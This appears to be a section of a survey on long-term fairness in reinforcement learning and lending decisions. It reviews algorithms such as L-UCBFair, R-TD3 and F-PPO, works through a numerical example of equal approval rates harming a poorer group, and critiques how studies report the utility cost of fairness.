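The theorems in the previous section assume that the bank knows how people respond to its decisions. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab et al., 2023) drops this assumption. In its formulation, the state is the distribution of features, qualifications and group membership in the population, and the action is a classifier, such as a score threshold for each group. The learner must maximise total utility over a fixed number of steps while keeping total disparity within a limit, and it learns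 by making real decisions.

The L-UCBFair algorithm learns a fairness weight by dual ascent and adds a bonus to actions whose effects are uncertain. With high probability, its total loss of utility and total excess disparity after K episodes are both provably at most proportional to √K, so the average of each per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. However, disparity is added up across episodes before it is compared with the limit, so an episode well within the limit can make up for one that breaks it.

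The proof also requires that rewards and changes in the population be linear in a known set of features. Before the experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that roughly satisfied this condition, so the tests started with some prior information.

Their second algorithm, R-TD3, has no guarantee. It adapts TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and raises the fairness weight during each episode. At step τ of H, the objective is (1 − τ/H) times the loss plus τ/H times the disparity. In terms of J, λ = τ/(H − τ). With 150 steps, λ is about 0.01 at the first step, 1 halfway through and 149 at the second-to-last. The policy can therefore allow a large disparity early on if this leads to a fairer population later.

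Yin and colleagues tested both algorithms on two simulated populations, one synthetic and one based on US census data. In both, people adopt whichever behaviour is more rewarding in their group. They compared the algorithms with policies that optimised only the current step, some of which also had a fairness penalty.

In the census simulation, a short-sighted policy penalized for unequal approval rates led to different qualification rates across groups, and its approval disparity grew over time. The reinforcement learners raised qualification rates in both groups and had lower average losses. In a synthetic population where high approval rates made people less qualified, L-UCBFair gave up some immediate utility but did better over the whole episode.

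The short-sighted policies were weak baselines, though. Utility in these tests was the share of people who were both qualified and approved, with no deduction for approving unqualified people. A policy could therefore maximise short-run utility by approving everybody, which no real lender would do.

A more informative test used a utility that also rewarded correct rejections and compared R-TD3 with the same algorithm without a fairness term. Both planned over all 150 steps, and the fairness term reduced total disparity but increased total loss. The reinforcement learners' advantage over short-sighted policies therefore came at least partly from planning ahead.

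### The population that a policy creates

A lender that compares policies on past applicants may choose badly, because each policy changes who applies later and what scores they have. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy would also have been better for the lender. For each fairness weight, they find the best policy on the original population. They then let each policy change people's scores once and compare the policies again.

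The two fairness terms are the gap between the groups' rejection rates and the rejection rate of the worse-off group. If the lender pays only for the loans it makes, the most profitable threshold is where an applicant's expected profit is zero. Lending to someone just below that threshold costs almost nothing in the current round, and if the person repays, they become a more profitable customer. Therefore, under fairly mild assumptions, putting a small weight on the worse-off group's rejection rate improves the lender's results in the next round, as long as repayment raises scores at all.

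Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, who made up 88% and 12% of the data. A repaid loan earned the lender 1, while a default cost the lender 5 and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. The lender's most profitable threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The table shows their weights converted to λ.

| Points gained by repaying | λ below which a fairer policy is better for both sides | Threshold for Black applicants at that λ |
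|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.10 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.37 | 550 |

With 75 points for repayment, for example, any λ below 0.23 was a poor choice, because a higher λ would have improved the lender's result in the next round or reduced rejections of Black applicants, without making either worse. The threshold for white applicants didn't change.

A penalty on the gap, by contrast, also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at λ of about 0.67. Because white applicants were the large majority, the profit lost through this levelling down outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender in this simulation did best with λ = 0.

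These comparisons count only the round after the scores have changed, so they leave out what the lender loses on its extra loans in the first round. The comparison policies also do not account for how lending changes scores. A lender that planned for those changes might lower its threshold even without a fairness term.

If a lender measures its loss by accuracy, harming borrowers can even lower that loss. Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, so rejecting them is a mistake 45% of the time. If the lender approves them and they default, their chance of repaying the next loan might fall to 10%. Rejecting them would then be a mistake only 10% of the time, so the default makes the lender's later decisions more accurate.

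Valdrighi and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where defaults lowered credit scores and repayments left them unchanged. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants became less qualified, while the lender's accuracy improved at first. When the lender instead counted only profits and losses on loans, the fairness term never improved its results. A negative price of fairness is therefore good news only if the utility measure can't rise when borrowers are harmed.

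### Fair at each step, harmful over time

Liu and colleagues proved that a rule requiring each round of decisions to be fair can harm the group it is meant to protect. A small example shows how much both the group and the bank can lose.

Suppose a bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when the borrower defaults. The borrower gains 50 points by repaying and loses 100 by defaulting. Of the 100 applicants in the poorer group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. Of the 900 applicants in the richer group, 720 have a 90% chance and 180 have a 50% chance.

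Only loans to people with a 90% chance of repaying make money, so a bank that maximises profit approves 20% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer one. To equalise the approval rates, it has to lend to more of the poorer group or fewer of the richer one. The richer group is nine times as large and brings in nearly all the profit, so the bank keeps that group's rate at 80% and raises the poorer group's to match.

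| Share of poorer group approved | Average change in the group's score | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7 | 370 |
| 40% | +8 | 360 |
| 60% | +3 | 330 |
| 80% | −2 | 300 |

With equal approval rates, the poorer group's average score falls by 2 points, but it would have risen by 7 if the bank had maximised profit. The richer group gains 28 points in both cases, so the difference between the groups' average scores grows by 30 points instead of 21. The bank also loses 19% of its profit. In the next round, the poorer group has fewer applicants who are likely to repay, so the bank must make even more bad loans to keep approval rates equal.

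The second column is what Liu and colleagues call an outcome curve. They prove that a small group is especially at risk, because the bank's cheapest way to match the approval rates is to change the small group's rate. If the group sizes in this example were reversed, the bank would instead cut the richer group's approval rate to 20%.

A penalty can do better than an exact requirement. If λ is between 0.5 and 1.5 per percentage point of the gap, the bank stops at 40%, where the poorer group gains most and the price of fairness is only 3%. If λ is between 1.5 and 4.5, the bank goes to 80% and harms the group. A designer who can predict the changes in scores can avoid this risk by maximising the poorer group's improvement directly, with a limit on lost profit, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

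They also show that harm is less likely if the bank underestimates the poorer group's ability to repay. The bank then lends too little to begin with, so some of the extra loans go to creditworthy applicants it had wrongly rejected.

### Balancing the present and the future

This example covers one round. In 2019 and 2020, D'Amour, Atwood and colleagues released open-source simulators for studying a policy's effects over many rounds, in settings including lending, college admissions and the spread of a disease. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these simulators to test F-PPO, a version of PPO with separate methods for short-term and long-term fairness.

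For long-term fairness, F-PPO uses the adjusted advantage described earlier. For short-term fairness, it replaces the action the policy has just chosen when another action would reduce the current disparity and the policy gives the two actions similar probabilities. If the maximum allowed difference is 0.2, for example, a lender's decision can be reversed only when the approval probability is between 40% and 60%.

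The researchers say this restriction protects utility because it allows changes only to decisions the policy is unsure about. But in the lending test, they loosened it as training went on. Under their formula, the permitted difference reaches 0.99 after 350 rounds of training, so the program can then reverse decisions that the policy makes with up to 99.7% probability. Replacing actions also means the updates no longer follow the exact policy gradient, which assumes that the policy itself chose the actions.

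They compared F-PPO with plain PPO, POCAR and a simple rule designed for each task.

| Task | F-PPO | POCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Small gap in true positive rates, most similar credit scores | Small gap in true positive rates, least similar credit scores |
| Incident monitoring | Fairest in the long term, with high reward | Fairest in the short term, among the worst on reward and long-term fairness |
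| Vaccination | Fairest in the long term, with better short-term fairness than plain PPO | Fairest in the short term, with the lowest reward |

In lending, POCAR kept the gap in true positive rates below 0.1 while the groups' credit scores drifted further apart, as in the example above but over many rounds. F-PPO also kept the gap below 0.1, and the groups' scores moved closer together. All the methods earned similar rewards, so F-PPO gave up almost no reward for fairness in that simulator.

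In the vaccination task, the simple rule of vaccinating the healthy person with the most infected neighbours protected the most people and was the least fair. Long-term fairness seems to have reduced utility only a little in lending, but more when vaccine doses were scarce. The lending and monitoring results are averages over only ten test runs, and the researchers tuned F-PPO separately for each task.

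### Comparing reported costs

The table collects changes in utility from studies described in this and earlier sections, expressed as percentages of the comparison policy's result.

| Setting | Study | Comparison policy | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | Ge and colleagues | Same method with no effective limit | −20% to −69% in ranking accuracy |
| Collecting resources on a grid | *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* | PPO trained on total reward | −3% and −31% in reward |
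| Planting and eating berries | La Malfa and colleagues | Plain PPO | −44% to −56% in reward |
| Simulated lending | Palit and colleagues | Same learner trained on profit | About −67% in profit |
| Entrepreneurship programme | Bian and colleagues | Policy trained on reward alone | −4% in reward |
| Diagnosis from medical scans | Dai and colleagues | GRPO | +0.4% to +2.7% in accuracy |
| General knowledge questions | *TriAlign* | Model before fine-tuning | +5% in accuracy |

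The comparison policies differ too much for these results to show that fairness lowers utility in lending but not in medicine. TriAlign's gain is relative to a model without any of the extra training, so it includes the benefit of that training. The medical models were compared with another trained model, but not necessarily the best one possible.

The studies also differed in how much fairness improved. Palit and colleagues' learner overcorrected the wealth gap, and a smaller λ would have reduced utility less. The berry-eating agents lost about half of their reward with little or no improvement in how they shared it. A percentage loss in utility is hard to judge without knowing how much fairness improved.

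A percentage loss also depends on where zero utility is set. In the lending example, profit falls from 0.40 to 0.32 at λ = 1, a loss of 20%. If the lender also has fixed costs of 0.30, profit falls from 0.10 to 0.02, a loss of 80%, although the policy and the money lost are the same. This is a particular problem for simulated rewards, which often have an arbitrary zero. The rewards in Bian and colleagues' insurance data were negative, so a percentage change has no clear meaning there.

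The studies also differ in time span and population, which adds to the problem. The programme and medical studies measure one-off decisions, while the lending simulation lets wealth build up over many rounds. A study that stops early includes the losses from investing in a group but misses the later profits. It can also miss later defaults that make the group poorer. Most of the figures describe fully trained policies, so they exclude any losses to people and decision-makers during training.
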